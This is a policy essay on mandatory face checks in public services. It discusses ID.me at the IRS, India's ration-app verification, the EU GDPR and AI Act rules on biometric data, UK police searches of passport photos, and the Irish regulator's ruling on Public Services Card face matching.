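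Face checks can reduce exclusion when they replace a demand for records. In his memo, Vought acknowledges that young people and Americans abroad may have few official records, and he lets agencies offer them an alternative to Login.gov. A 19-year-old with a passport and no credit history would probably do better with a selfie than with questions about loans. But if the service requires a selfie, a phone account and an address history, each requirement gives applicants another way to fail.

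Some services may not need such a strict check. Economic Security Project's *Direct File and identity verification* concludes that identity verification was a barrier in 2024 and 2025 for users of Direct File, the free tax filing service that the IRS ran. The IRS correctly applied the federal guidance of the time, but the result was inconsistent with how it treated private filing software. A stricter check on the free public service is hard to defend if an impostor can file through a private one.

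### The case for conditional use

Supporters of the middle position assume that agencies can measure and reduce differences in accuracy between groups, and that an alternative route can protect people who still fail the check. They would therefore let a service use face checks if it tests its own system, publishes the results and keeps the alternative open.

Several officials ask for parts of this, though few state all of it. GAO recommended in 2025 that the IRS set measurable goals for its identity checks, evaluate the checks regularly and apply its own AI oversight rules to the AI they use, and the IRS agreed. In March 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to GSA and the Social Security Administration about problems with Login.gov that "disproportionately affect elderly individuals, people with disabilities, and those with limited digital literacy". He asked for clear instructions and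 strong phone and in-person help, so that people who need help can still get access (letter reproduced in Capitol Releases, 2026).

The published tests support the first premise for large groups. They provide no evidence for small groups, such as people with facial paralysis, so for them the alternative route has to be sufficient on its own.

The IRS case is the best test of whether an agency keeps to such conditions. The IRS hired ID.me in June 2021, and by early 2022 it planned to make a selfie part of creating an online account. Members of both parties objected. Republicans on the Senate Finance Committee wrote to IRS Commissioner Charles Rettig on 3 February, according to Thomson Reuters' *Under Pressure from Congress, The IRS won’t use Facial Recognition*. Four days later, the IRS (2022) announced that it would move away from using a third party for facial recognition.

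In a second statement on 21 February, the IRS (2022) kept ID.me's selfie check, although people often remember the agency as having dropped the company. It added a live video interview that used no biometric data, and promised to delete selfies and to work towards offering Login.gov after that year's filing deadline. In instructions for tax professionals, the IRS (2023) said the selfie route took 5 to 10 minutes. The video route accepted a wider range of documents, but its length depended on demand.

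This was a reasonable alternative in principle, since it led to the same account without a face comparison. The other two conditions were less well met. Users opened the protected applications more than 150 million times between June 2021 and November 2024, and the IRS committed $234.7 million to ID.me's licences and support up to April 2025. But GAO found no documented evaluation by the IRS, which relied on the company's own assessments.

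The IRS paid only for users who passed the identity check. ID.me's reseller argued that this rewarded good performance. It gave ID.me a reason to help honest users, but it also rewarded leniency towards impostors, so the agency needed an independent measure of fraud.

The promise about Login.gov took more than four years to keep. In December 2025, the IRS even removed Login.gov as a way to register for e-Services, its system for tax professionals, according to its *IRM Procedural Update* (2025). In January 2026, the agency gave ID.me a no-bid contract worth more than $1 billion. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, ID.me was still the only way to sign in to most IRS services that June.

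In August 2026, Vought told agencies to use Login.gov for identity verification unless it didn't meet a service's particular needs. Robles (2026), in *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites*, notes that commercial providers remain an option. By late October the IRS accepted either Login.gov or ID.me, a commercial provider. But that same week the Treasury, its parent department, began requiring ID.me for TreasuryDirect, the only website where people can buy and redeem US savings bonds.

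Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Treasury to delay this until after the 2027 tax deadline. They argued that the holders of these bonds are mostly older people who may lack the digital skills to switch. A Treasury official replied that ID.me protects users against identity theft. Much of the dispute is about who should run the check. The senators recommend Login.gov, which also compares faces at the higher level, but they note that it also offers verification at post offices.

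Supporters of wider use object that the conditions weaken security. After 2022, the IRS required ID.me to delete biometric data within 24 to 48 hours in most cases. ID.me officials told GAO that the privacy rules lacked supporting data and had led to "a degraded fraud posture". This is plausible, because a company that has deleted a selfie can't later check whether the same face appears under another name. ID.me could support the claim with its own fraud records.

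Opponents can reply that agencies make such promises under pressure and then neglect them, and the IRS's record offers considerable evidence for this. Defenders of conditional use can answer the objection, but only by going beyond recommendations and requiring an agency to publish its test results before making the check mandatory, and to suspend the requirement if the alternative stops working.

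### The case against making it a condition

The third argument is that even rare errors fall on people who can't do without the service. Their consent means little when refusing means losing the benefit, and once a government has built the system, it will find more uses for it.

Wyden and Warren make part of this argument when they object to people handing over sensitive data "as the price of accessing essential government services". In a post that PPC Land quotes, Martin Focazio, a consultant who used ID.me for the IRS in June 2026, wrote of the consent screen that "the other option was...there was no other option." The phone, the post and a local office were also available, and the video interview may have been. But Focazio evidently didn't think he had a choice, and an alternative that users don't know about can't make their consent free. The phone is also a doubtful substitute, since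 Collins found that taxpayers who needed help "often struggled to get it".

The most serious test of the first premise is in India. The Poshan Tracker is a government app that records the work of anganwadi centres, which provide childcare and nutrition. Since July 2025, pregnant and breastfeeding women have had to pass a face check to collect take-home rations. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reported at the time that the workers who hand out the food warned of technical failures and missed rations.

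The check first matches a person's face and a code sent by phone against the Aadhaar record, a step the ministry says happens only once. Then, when a woman comes for her ration, the app compares her face with a stored photo. In a report from one centre, BOOM describes a worker telling a woman to hold her face straight and blink, and suggesting she pull her scarf over her head as in the earlier photo.

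By June 2026, 97.87% of 43.7 million eligible people had completed the verification, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026), which left 932,322 people unmatched. The completion rate in August 2025 was 76.9%, according to I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog. Two members of parliament, including Mansoor Ali Khan, asked how many people had received their food late or not at all, but the ministry didn't provide the figures.

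Neither side can tell from the matching rate who received food. Some of the 932,322 who did not match may have received it anyway because a worker ignored the app, and some who did match may have failed later at the counter. Figures from December 2025 suggest that enrolment can far exceed collection. Deccan Herald reported that about 91% of children had completed the paperwork but only 52.68% had received benefits through the system. These percentages are uncertain because the totals in the same report give 95% and 59%, and they may leave out rations handed out without the app.

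Karnataka had matched 99.94% of its eligible people, Kerala 90.91% and Arunachal Pradesh 74.99%, all with the same app. These differences probably have more to do with phones, connections, paperwork and how each state keeps its lists than with the algorithm. According to BOOM, the government recorded trouble with low-memory phones, codes that didn't arrive and slow face scans during the pilot, and said it had then improved the app.

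Some people are excluded by paperwork before any face check, so removing the check wouldn't get them registered. Decode's *India’s Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) describes a four-year-old in Jharkhand who attends preschool every day but isn't registered in the app because of a problem with her birth certificate.

BOOM also reports that pregnant women have been denied food because of face recognition, and that the ministry hasn't disclosed whether anyone tested the software on them beforehand. These reports show that exclusion happens, but not how often. Even a low failure rate could affect many people, because centres distribute rations twice a month. If each collection had an independent 1% chance of failure, about 21% of women would fail at least once in a year's 24 collections. If the failures came from lasting problems instead, the same 1% of women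 would fail every time and could go without rations for the whole year.

The ministry lists several safeguards, including offline face matching, a helpline in 17 languages, and the option for a woman who can't come to the centre to nominate someone to collect for her. These are useful, but none clearly helps a woman who comes to the centre but whose face doesn't match. She needs a rule requiring the worker to give her the food and fix the record afterwards. Aadhaar in general is more flexible, since its operator supports several kinds of authentication, partly to deal with failures (Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026)).

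Evidence from both countries gives some support to the premise about further uses. India began the ration check as a pilot in August 2024, expanded it nationwide that December, made it mandatory in July 2025, and was extending it to young children by March 2026. In the United States, a tool used for tax accounts now also controls access to savings bonds. But these expansions add more of the same kind of check, and each might be justified on its own. Using the images for a different purpose, such as police searches of passport photos, is a more serious concern.

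ID.me says it never sells or shares biometric data and doesn't match it against outside databases. For the IRS, it also deletes selfies automatically, except in cases of "suspicious or fraudulent activity". Honest people whom the system wrongly flags may therefore lose access and also have their images kept.

### Where the arguments part

Much of the disagreement would shrink if agencies published a few numbers. Suppose a million honest people and 10,000 impostors apply for a payment of $1,000. The existing check stops 70% of the impostors, and adding a face check raises this to 95%. The face check would then stop another 2,500 impostors and save $2.5 million. If it also wrongly rejected 5% of the honest applicants, 50,000 people would be affected.

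If an alternative route gets 90% of those people through, 5,000 lose their payments and the requirement withholds $5 million from people entitled to it. If the alternative works for 98%, 1,000 lose their payments and the requirement withholds $1 million. With the same algorithm, the requirement could therefore save either more or less money than it wrongly withholds, depending on how well the office runs the alternative.

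The first fact in dispute is how many impostors a face check stops that other checks would have missed, not counting those who then switch to another route. Supporters assume the number is large. To estimate it, the IRS could start with ID.me's reports of fraudsters who got through, but it would also need to compare the results with those of similar services that don't use a face check.

The second question is who fails each kind of check. For the IRS, the closest available figures are Rettig's 70% and 40%, which aren't broken down by age, race, disability or income. A useful test would put the same applicants through a face check, a records check and an assisted interview, and count those who give up on each. If the records check excluded more poor or young people than the face check, the equity case against face matching would be much weaker.

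The third is what happens after a failure. Conditional use is defensible if nearly everyone who fails gets the same service soon afterwards. Otherwise, the case against a requirement is strong. The acceptable delay depends on the service. A two-week delay is a nuisance for someone redeeming a savings bond, but it means a missed ration for a pregnant woman.

The fourth is whether limits on further use will last once a system is in place. That depends on what agencies do over many years, so it can't be tested before launch.

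Better data wouldn't remove every disagreement, because some people would object to a compulsory face scan even if it never failed, and others would accept a few wrongful refusals to stop a large fraud. But no one yet knows how many wrongful refusals the Indian requirement causes. The ministry could begin to find out by checking whether the 932,322 people it hadn't matched in June received their rations.

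## When a face image counts as biometric data in law

A passport photo in a government file is always personal data, because the government knows whose face it is. Stricter rules apply if software processes the image in a way that makes it biometric data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the handling of personal data, and Britain kept an almost identical version, the UK GDPR, after it left the EU. The EU's AI Act, which has no British equivalent, regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are.

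### The GDPR definition

The GDPR and a companion directive on police data gave EU law its first definition of biometric data, as Kindt (2023) notes. The wording is in Article 4(14), which Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* reproduces. It sets three conditions:

- The data are "personal data resulting from specific technical processing".
- The processing concerns a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics".
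- The results "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.

The article lists facial images and fingerprint data as examples of biometric data, but Recital 51, part of the explanatory introduction that courts use to interpret the regulation, limits when photographs count. They count only when somebody processes them by "a specific technical means" that allows unique identification or authentication, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 51 UK GDPR*. In practice, a photo usually becomes biometric data when software turns it into a template. A clerk who recognises someone from a photo on a screen has not created biometric data, because looking at a picture isn't technical processing.

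Ordinary personal data need only relate to someone who can be identified, even indirectly, according to *Key data protection concepts*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. *Legal nature biometric data* argues that biometric data require a higher threshold of identification. For example, a note reading "mouth open" in a named applicant's file is personal data, but the note alone couldn't identify the applicant because it could describe millions of other people.

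Article 9 of the GDPR then bans the processing of especially sensitive data, including "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", unless an exception applies. The ban probably covers face verification too. Recital 51 mentions authentication in a passage about sensitive data, and the European Commission has proposed an exception for verification that would be pointless if the ban didn't already cover it. A lawyer could still argue that verification falls outside the ban, because Article 4 distinguishes between data that "allow" identification and data that "confirm" it, and a comparison with a passport only confirms a claim.

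### The AI Act definitions

The AI Act's definition of biometric data has the same first two conditions as the GDPR's but leaves out unique identification. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 14 Biometric data*, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR, so the difference may not matter much. But the recital adds that biometric data can also be used to categorise people or recognise their emotions, and neither requires knowing who they are.

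How an agency uses the data matters more. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* defines biometric identification, beside the list of high-risk uses, as automated recognition of human features to establish who someone is by comparing their biometric data with data in a database. Article 3(36) defines biometric verification as an automated one-to-one comparison of a person's biometric data with data provided earlier. This includes authentication, such as unlocking a phone.

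Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. The list in Annex III includes remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and systems that infer sensitive attributes such as ethnicity from biometric data. "Remote" means that the person takes no active part. The list excludes verification if its "sole purpose" is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

Migration, asylum and border control have a separate entry. It covers systems for detecting, recognising or identifying people, "with the exception of verification of travel documents" (recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The exception plainly covers testing whether a passport is genuine. It probably also covers the face comparison at a border gate, though the wording is less explicit, because comparing the holder with the photo is a large part of checking a passport. A gate that also searches for the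 traveller's face among other people's photos does more than verify a document.

### Five cases

The table applies both laws to an agency in an EU country.

| Case | Biometric data? | Use under the AI Act | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored passport photo | Not until software makes a template | None while only stored | No |
| Mouth-open test | No | Neither verification nor identification | No |
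| Selfie compared with a passport chip | Yes | Verification | No |
| Search for duplicate passport applications | Yes | Identification | Probably not |
| Police search of passport photos | Yes | Remote identification | Yes |

An answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2018) stated that collecting a simple JPEG image and printing it on the country's Public Services Card did not involve special category data. This is right only for collecting and printing. To search its photos, an agency needs a template of each one, and it would normally store the templates because remaking millions of them for every search would be slow. A photo in a searchable gallery therefore probably already has biometric data attached to it.

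The mouth-open test for passport photos measures how far a mouth is open. That measurement can't identify anyone. The test also isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission, in its examples for applying the Act, says that merely observing a smile isn't emotion recognition, and an open mouth is no different. The same reasoning covers tests of head angle, exposure and closed eyes. These conclusions could change if a supplier's software made a face template during the check, so an agency needs to ask how the software works.

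The photo compliance check can therefore fall outside the special rules on biometric data even though it can reject some groups more often than others. In the BBC's test, the British checker gave darker-skinned women's photos a poor grade more than twice as often as lighter-skinned men's. That checker would not fall under Article 9, while a selfie check would, even if its error rates were the same for every group. Both laws classify systems mainly by whether they identify people or infer something sensitive about them, and a system can reject someone without doing either. General data protection law and discrimination law still apply to the photo check, as a later section explains.

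When an identity check compares a selfie with the photo on a passport chip, the software makes a template from each image and compares the two. It therefore processes biometric data, even if it deletes both templates a second later. The Commission's examples of verification that is not high-risk include logging in to a bank account and a roadside police check that compares a fingerprint solely with the one on an identity card. This exclusion from the high-risk category requires that the sole purpose be to confirm the user's claimed identity, so if an online service also searches for the selfie among earlier applicants, the exclusion won't cover that search.

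Searching a photo database for duplicate applications clearly involves biometric data under the GDPR and identification under the AI Act, but it is less clear whether that identification is remote. The Commission says that a stadium gate that checks for banned visitors is not remote, because people actively step in front of it. Passport applicants also take part, in a sense, by submitting a photo. But someone applying under a second name hardly takes part in being identified, and everyone else in the database submitted a photo years ago for another reason. For visas, the AI Act's separate entry on migration makes high-risk status more likely, because the search tries to recognise a person rather than verify a document.

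A police facial recognition search closely resembles a use the Commission lists as high-risk, which is identifying a suspected burglar from a camera on private property. The suspect takes no part in the identification. EU police forces follow the companion directive instead of the GDPR, but both define biometric data the same way.

The Commission's examples don't bind the courts, which could still draw these lines elsewhere.

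### What the Digital Omnibus changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an effort to cut compliance costs. The AI part is now law, but the GDPR part is not.

The AI part, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postpones the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. An EU police force that searches passport photos therefore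 won't face the high-risk duties until December 2027.

The regulation also eases a limit on testing photo checks for bias. The AI Act already let suppliers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The ninth recital of the new regulation extends this permission to agencies that use high-risk systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI systems, where it is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Its example is software that assesses applications for public permits or licences. A passport office in the EU could probably now use ethnicity data to test whether its photo checker rejects some groups more often, but the permission does not oblige it to run the test.

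The proposed GDPR amendments would add an exception to Article 9 for verification, provided that the biometric data or the means of verifying them are under the person's sole control. The clearest example is a phone that stores its owner's template and makes the comparison itself. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a selfie sent to an agency's server for comparison with the photo on a passport chip. EU member states agreed their position on the amendments on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament still has to agree to any final text, so for now Article 9 applies to verification as before.

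### Whether verification deserves lighter rules

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 17*, the AI Act leaves verification off the high-risk list because verification probably affects people's rights much less than systems that can process the data of large numbers of people without their involvement.

This is convincing as an argument about surveillance. A traveller at a border gate knows about the camera and decides when to stand in front of it. The software compares two images rather than searching a crowd, so a false match can't put a stranger under suspicion. The reference photo is stored on the chip in the traveller's passport, and the gate can delete the new picture.

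The comparison with surveillance is less convincing for services that people can't do without. The Commission counts stepping in front of the system as active participation, even if the person has no real choice. A pregnant woman in India who must face a camera to collect her food ration participates actively in that sense. She also faces a risk that the comparison leaves out. If verification misses a genuine match, she may go without food, whereas a police search that misses one lets a suspect go unnoticed.

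Supporters of lighter rules can argue that the AI Act doesn't need to protect people from wrongful refusals because the GDPR and discrimination law already do. That is reasonable if those laws lead agencies to test their systems and publish the results, but the record so far, including the British photo checker and the American tax agency, isn't encouraging.

Another objection is that a database built for verification can later be searched. A system that compares a face with a chip and deletes the result leaves nothing to search, but a central store of everyone's photos can be used for any purpose the government later approves. Britain has such a store, and the police already use it. The sole-control condition in the GDPR proposal would limit its exception to designs with less of this risk, which seems a better dividing line than participation alone.

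### Police searches of British passport photos

HM Passport Office keeps all passport data, including photos, for 80 years. In October 2023 Chris Philp, then policing minister, told an event about shoplifting that the Home Office would ask police to search the passport database and others when investigating any kind of crime. The Home Office later denied running searches for such general purposes. *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* (Wilding and Hymas, January 2024) revealed that forces had already made hundreds of these searches.

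Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, then obtained more figures under freedom of information law. The figures appear in Privacy International's *Revealed*, where the passport column covers 31 police forces.

| Year | Searches of passport photos | Searches of immigration photos |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | Not given |
| 2023 | 417 | 16 |
| 2024 | 377 (January to October) | 102 |
| 2025 | Not given | 34 (January to mid-May) |

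Privacy International says the number of passport searches "skyrocketed", which is fair for the years up to 2023, but growth then slowed. At the same pace, the 2024 total would have been about 450, up 8% on the year before, and immigration searches in 2025 would have fallen slightly to about 90. Both annual totals are small compared with the more than 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds photos of people the police have arrested.

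But each passport search can involve far more people who have done nothing wrong. The passport database has over 58 million searchable photos and the immigration database about 92 million. If every search covered all the passport photos, the 417 searches in 2023 involved about 24 billion comparisons. If each search is treated as a series of separate comparisons with a false match rate of one in a million, a search would have produced about 58 false matches on average before anyone reviewed them.

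#### The legal basis and the challenge

No statute specifically allows police searches of passport photos. The Passport Office processes the photos under the Royal Prerogative, the powers that ministers hold without an act of Parliament. It relies on the prerogative and common law to search them for the police. Immigration photos have a firmer legal basis in section 21 of the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 and in regulations.

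In August 2025 Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch and Nuno Guerreiro de Sousa of Privacy International wrote to the Home Office and the Metropolitan Police threatening legal action. They argued that the searches had no clear legal basis, that nobody had told Parliament or the public about them, and that no published policy limited them. Privacy International also cites *S and Marper v UK*, a 2008 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found that police had violated the right to privacy by keeping the DNA of people whose charges had been dropped. Privacy International interprets the judgment as ruling out a national biometric database without a specific legal framework.

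The comparison with *Marper* is arguable. That case concerned samples that the police held, whereas the police receive only the results of a passport search. But almost nobody in the passport database has ever been arrested, and they gave their photos to travel. No court appears to have ruled on the challenge.

It may have had some effect anyway. The Home Office told the campaigners that it was working on a policy, and the page for its *Facial image search requests caseworker guidance* (2025) shows that it published one on 15 September 2025.

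#### The current rules

The version in force is the Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations* (2026). Police can't search the photos themselves, so they send an image to specialist Home Office staff, who may run the search only for serious crime, national security or a serious risk to life. The force must have tried every other reasonable way to identify the person, and an officer of about inspector rank normally approves the request.

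Serious crime means any sexual offence, or an offence that could normally bring at least two years in prison and involves violence, grooming, online criminality or substantial financial gain. Ordinary shoplifting would presumably not qualify, but "online criminality" is vague and could include a lot of minor fraud. The guidance also refers to a "person of interest", so the police don't have to suspect the person of a crime.

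If the search finds someone, the police may receive the person's name, date of birth, nationality, sex marker and passport number, and sometimes an address. At least two members of staff must first compare the images by eye and confirm the match. These checks will remove many false matches, but the earlier evidence on passport officers suggests they won't remove them all, particularly if the second reviewer knows what the first decided. The guidance warns that the result is not an expert opinion.

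It also accepts that a search could affect the privacy of everyone in the database, even those who don't match, which is close to the campaigners' main point. The two sides disagree about whether an internal policy, which the Home Office can rewrite at any time, is enough to justify the intrusion.

The rules are looser for the Home Office's own officers. Separate Home Office guidance from August 2026 lets immigration and border staff request searches for border security, customs revenue, immigration and nationality matters, and the investigation of any offence. They may also request one to check whether someone has obtained something they aren't legally entitled to. An introductory passage contradicts this list by limiting searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life. Staff outside the Passport Office must send it their requests for passport searches, but some have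 direct access to the immigration photos.

#### Plans for a new law

The government's next proposal could have given the police more access to passport and immigration photos. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office asked when police systems should be able to search these photos, and whether a senior officer or an independent body should approve each search. It cited a survey by the data protection regulator in which 68% of people were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching the passport database.

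Critics mostly argued about the safeguards. Gikay (2026), in *Response Home Office Consultation Biometrics FRT*, recommends requiring higher levels of authorisation for riskier police searches of databases built for other purposes. Liberty (2026), a human rights group, wants a model inspired by the EU's AI Act. The regulator, the ICO, supports responsible police use of facial recognition in its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), but insists that data protection law remain central.

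On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute that covers the police and other public bodies, with an independent regulator to enforce it. Its press release, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), says police systems will need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, but doesn't mention passport photos. Computer Weekly reported that when the consultation opened, the Home Office expected any new law to take about two years to pass. Until a new law passes, the main specific limits on police searches of passport photos are those the Home Office has set for itself.

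## Legal basis, necessity and consent

British police search passport photos under common law and an internal policy, which campaigners say is not a sufficient legal basis. Governments that run their own face checks can face the same objection. They have to answer three questions: which law authorises the check, whether it is necessary and proportionate, and, if they rely on consent, whether people were free to refuse. These need separate answers because a check that parliament has authorised may still go much too far, and a useful one may have no proper law behind it.

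Under the EU's GDPR, a public body using facial recognition usually relies on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest and requires a basis in EU or national law. To process biometric data, it also needs an exception to the ban in Article 9. A check is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would achieve the aim equally well, and proportionate only if the aim is important enough to justify the intrusion.

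### How the Irish check works

People in Ireland need a Public Services Card for welfare payments and many other Department of Social Protection services. To get one, they must complete an identity check called SAFE 2 registration. *In the matter of the Department of Social Protection* (2025), a decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes the process in detail.

Staff photograph the applicant. Software then makes a template from the photo and compares it with every other template the department holds. This is a one-to-many search for people who have already registered under another name. Since January 2021, the software has also compared each renewal photo with the same person's previous one (face verification).

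When the system searches the database for an applicant, staff review any score above the lower threshold, because the applicant may already be registered. When it compares a renewal photo with the person's earlier one, staff review any score below the upper threshold, because the new photo may show someone else. The search sent 35% of new registrations and 45% of renewals to staff, and the comparison sent 95% of renewals.

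The regulator thought these figures showed a low rate of successful matches, while the department took them as proof that it used biometrics carefully. Weak software alone can't easily explain a 95% referral rate, so the department had probably set its upper threshold very high.

By September 2021 the department held templates for 3,488,101 people, about 70% of the population. It kept them for each person's lifetime plus ten years. It ran the matching process about 992,000 times between January 2018 and September 2021. From May 2018 to March 2022, reviewers referred 73 cases of suspected identity fraud to investigators, and there were 20 convictions. There was roughly one referral for every 13,600 runs, although the periods don't quite match.

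### Which law authorised it

The department argued first that the GDPR didn't apply, because the matching served to prevent and detect crime and so came under the EU's directive on police data. The regulator disagreed, relying on *Puskar*, a 2017 judgment about a Slovak tax authority's list of suspected front men for companies. Under that judgment, the authority must have collected the data for the specific purpose of prosecution. It isn't enough that the data might later be useful in one.

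The department's other argument rested on Ireland's Social Welfare Consolidation Act 2005. The Act makes proof of identity a condition of receiving benefits and lets the minister ask claimants to have a photograph or other image taken in electronic form. A separate definition of "electronic" includes biometric technology.

European case law requires such a legal basis to be clear, precise and foreseeable, so that people can work out what the state may do to them. The Data Protection Commission found that the 2005 Act failed this test. The Act leaves the method of checking identity to the minister and provides no rules or safeguards for biometric matching. A claimant who read it would have had little reason to expect the department to compare their face with millions of others.

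The department replied that its published guide and privacy statement supplied the missing detail. This was probably its best argument, because in 2021 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice had suggested that a general law and a specific administrative request can together form a legal basis. The regulator answered it mainly for the Act's fraud provisions, which don't mention biometrics, so there is nothing in them for a guide to clarify. The argument is harder to dismiss for the identity provisions, which do cover biometrics, though only through a definition. But the guide is a weak safeguard because the department can rewrite it at any time.

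### Whether it was necessary

The department said that only software could compare photos on this scale, and that the regulator had named no workable alternative. Nobody could search 3.5 million photos by eye, so the department would need software to search everyone, but this does not show that it needs to search everyone.

The regulator accepted that a check can be proportionate even if it detects few frauds, and that it may deter other people from attempting fraud. It ruled against the department because the department hadn't shown that it needed the biometric data of virtually every applicant. Better evidence and a better law could therefore lead to a different ruling.

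One part of the regulator's reasoning is weak. In discussing how long the department keeps templates, the regulator says they can't be necessary to protect people's identities because staff had to review most cases. But even though the software sends a third of new registrations to staff, it still saves them from comparing each applicant with everyone else. It would be more useful to know how many of the 73 suspected frauds an ordinary document check would have missed.

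### The fines and what the decision left open

The regulator fined the department €550,000 in total. The legal maximum for a public body is normally €1 million.

| Infringement | GDPR provision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the principle of lawful processing | Article 5(1)(a) | €140,000 |
| No valid legal basis | Article 6(1) | €110,000 |
| No valid exception for biometric data | Article 9(1) | €110,000 |
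| Unlawful retention of templates | Article 5(1)(e) | €60,000 |
| Unclear information for applicants | Articles 13(1)(c) and 13(2)(a) | €90,000 |
| Incomplete impact assessment | Articles 35(7)(b) and (c) | €40,000 |

The department had written the impact assessment in February 2020 for a software upgrade. It listed 12 risks but didn't explain why the matching was necessary or consider that it might lack a lawful basis.

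The regulator also reprimanded the department and ordered it to stop processing biometric data for SAFE 2 registration within nine months unless it could identify a valid lawful basis. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces conclusion of investigation into use of facial matching technology* (2025), the findings were not against SAFE 2 registration in principle, and the inquiry found no evidence of poor security. The inquiry didn't cover differences in error rates between groups, so the decision doesn't show whether the software was biased.

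The decision also did not stop the department from requiring the card. In an earlier investigation, which ended in 2019, the regulator had found that the law let the department demand the card for its own services. But the department had no legal basis for issuing cards for use with other public bodies, according to the finding quoted in Digital Rights Ireland's *DRI #No2PSC Mass Action Continues Despite Ruling*. The department appealed against that investigation's findings but dropped the appeal in December 2021.

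### The appeal and the new bill

The department appealed to the High Court on 7 July 2025 (Irish Legal News, *Department of Social Protection to fight GDPR ruling in court*, 2025) and maintains that its processing is lawful. In the Irish Examiner's *Department facing 24 legal actions over use of biometric data* (2026), a spokesperson says the regulator was concerned not about harm but about a legal provision it considered insufficiently clear and precise. This account omits the findings on proportionality, retention, transparency and the impact assessment. The 24 legal actions in the headline are separate cases that people brought before the inquiry began, and they have not progressed.

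When the nine months ended on 9 March 2026, the department had neither identified a lawful basis nor stopped the processing, according to Irish Legal News' *Privacy campaigners warn of ‘legal quagmire’ with PSC ID plan* (2026). In May the regulator told a parliamentary committee that it had held preliminary talks with the department about legislation, but that the matter was now for the court (transcript in VideoParliament's *William Aird* (2026)). No judgment appears to be public yet.

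The government has meanwhile proposed a law about the card that doesn't address the face matching. The Department of Social Protection's *General Scheme of the Social Welfare and other Matters Bill 2026* (2026), an outline published in April 2026, would let people choose to use the card as proof of identity or age, for instance at a bank. Farries (2026), who directs a digital policy centre at University College Dublin, told the committee that the outline deals with how people use the card but not with the biometric system behind it. In September, The Irish Times' *Changes to Public Services Card will create ‘de facto’ national ID card* (2026) reported the opposition's view that the changes would create a national identity card in practice. If the bill passes in this form, the department will still need a clear law for the matching or a victory in court.

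### What the EU court accepted

The Irish decision does not rule out all compulsory biometrics. The EU's Court of Justice has twice accepted on the merits that people can be required to give fingerprints for an identity document.

In *Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013), the city of Bochum refused a passport to a German applicant who would not give fingerprints. An EU regulation required passports to contain a facial image and two fingerprints. The court agreed that taking and storing the prints interfered with privacy and data protection, but found this justified to prevent forgery and stop people from using someone else's passport.

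The applicant argued that fingerprint matching makes mistakes. The court replied that it didn't have to be wholly reliable, partly because a mismatch would not automatically lead to refusal at the border, and officials would instead check the traveller more closely. That reasoning matters for face checks because it depends on a person still being able to correct the error. It would offer much less support for a welfare system that stopped a payment as soon as two photos failed to match.

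*Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden* (2024) concerned the same requirement for identity cards. The court struck down the regulation because the EU had adopted it under the wrong legislative procedure; the correct one required unanimity among the member states. It kept the rules in force until the end of 2026 at the latest so that the EU could replace them, and the member states adopted a new regulation in June 2025. On the merits, the court again found the fingerprint requirement justified. It considered a facial image alone less effective because age, illness or surgery can change a face.

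The Data Protection Commission cited the Wiesbaden judgment when it considered the Irish department's low fraud figures, because the court had found that lawmakers need not wait until fraud is common to act. But the Irish system differed from the EU documents in several ways.

| | EU passports and identity cards | Irish registration |
|---|---|---|
| What the law specifies | A facial image and two fingerprints | Proof of identity, by a method the minister chooses |
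| Main comparison | The holder with their own document | The applicant with everyone already registered |
| Storage | In the document, with no central database under the EU rules | In a central database |
| Retention by the authority | For identity cards, normally 90 days at most after issue | Lifetime plus ten years |

The court relied mainly on a specific law, a narrow purpose and storage in a document that the holder keeps. It did not approve national databases. In *Schwarz* it said only that the passport regulation gave no legal basis for one, and in *Willems* (2015) it added that the regulation does not govern other uses of the data under national law. A government that wants to search passport photos for duplicates therefore needs a separate law and justification.

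### Why storage decided the airport opinion

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, addressed storage more directly in May 2024. The French regulator had asked whether airports and airlines could use facial recognition to move passengers through checkpoints such as bag drop and boarding, and the board examined four designs.

| Where the template is | Who controls access | Comparison | Could it comply with the GDPR? |
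|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | The passenger | One-to-one | Yes, with safeguards |
| In an airport database, encrypted | The passenger, who alone holds the key | One-to-one | Yes, with safeguards |
| In an airport database | The airport | One-to-many | No |
| In the cloud | The airline or its supplier | One-to-many | No |

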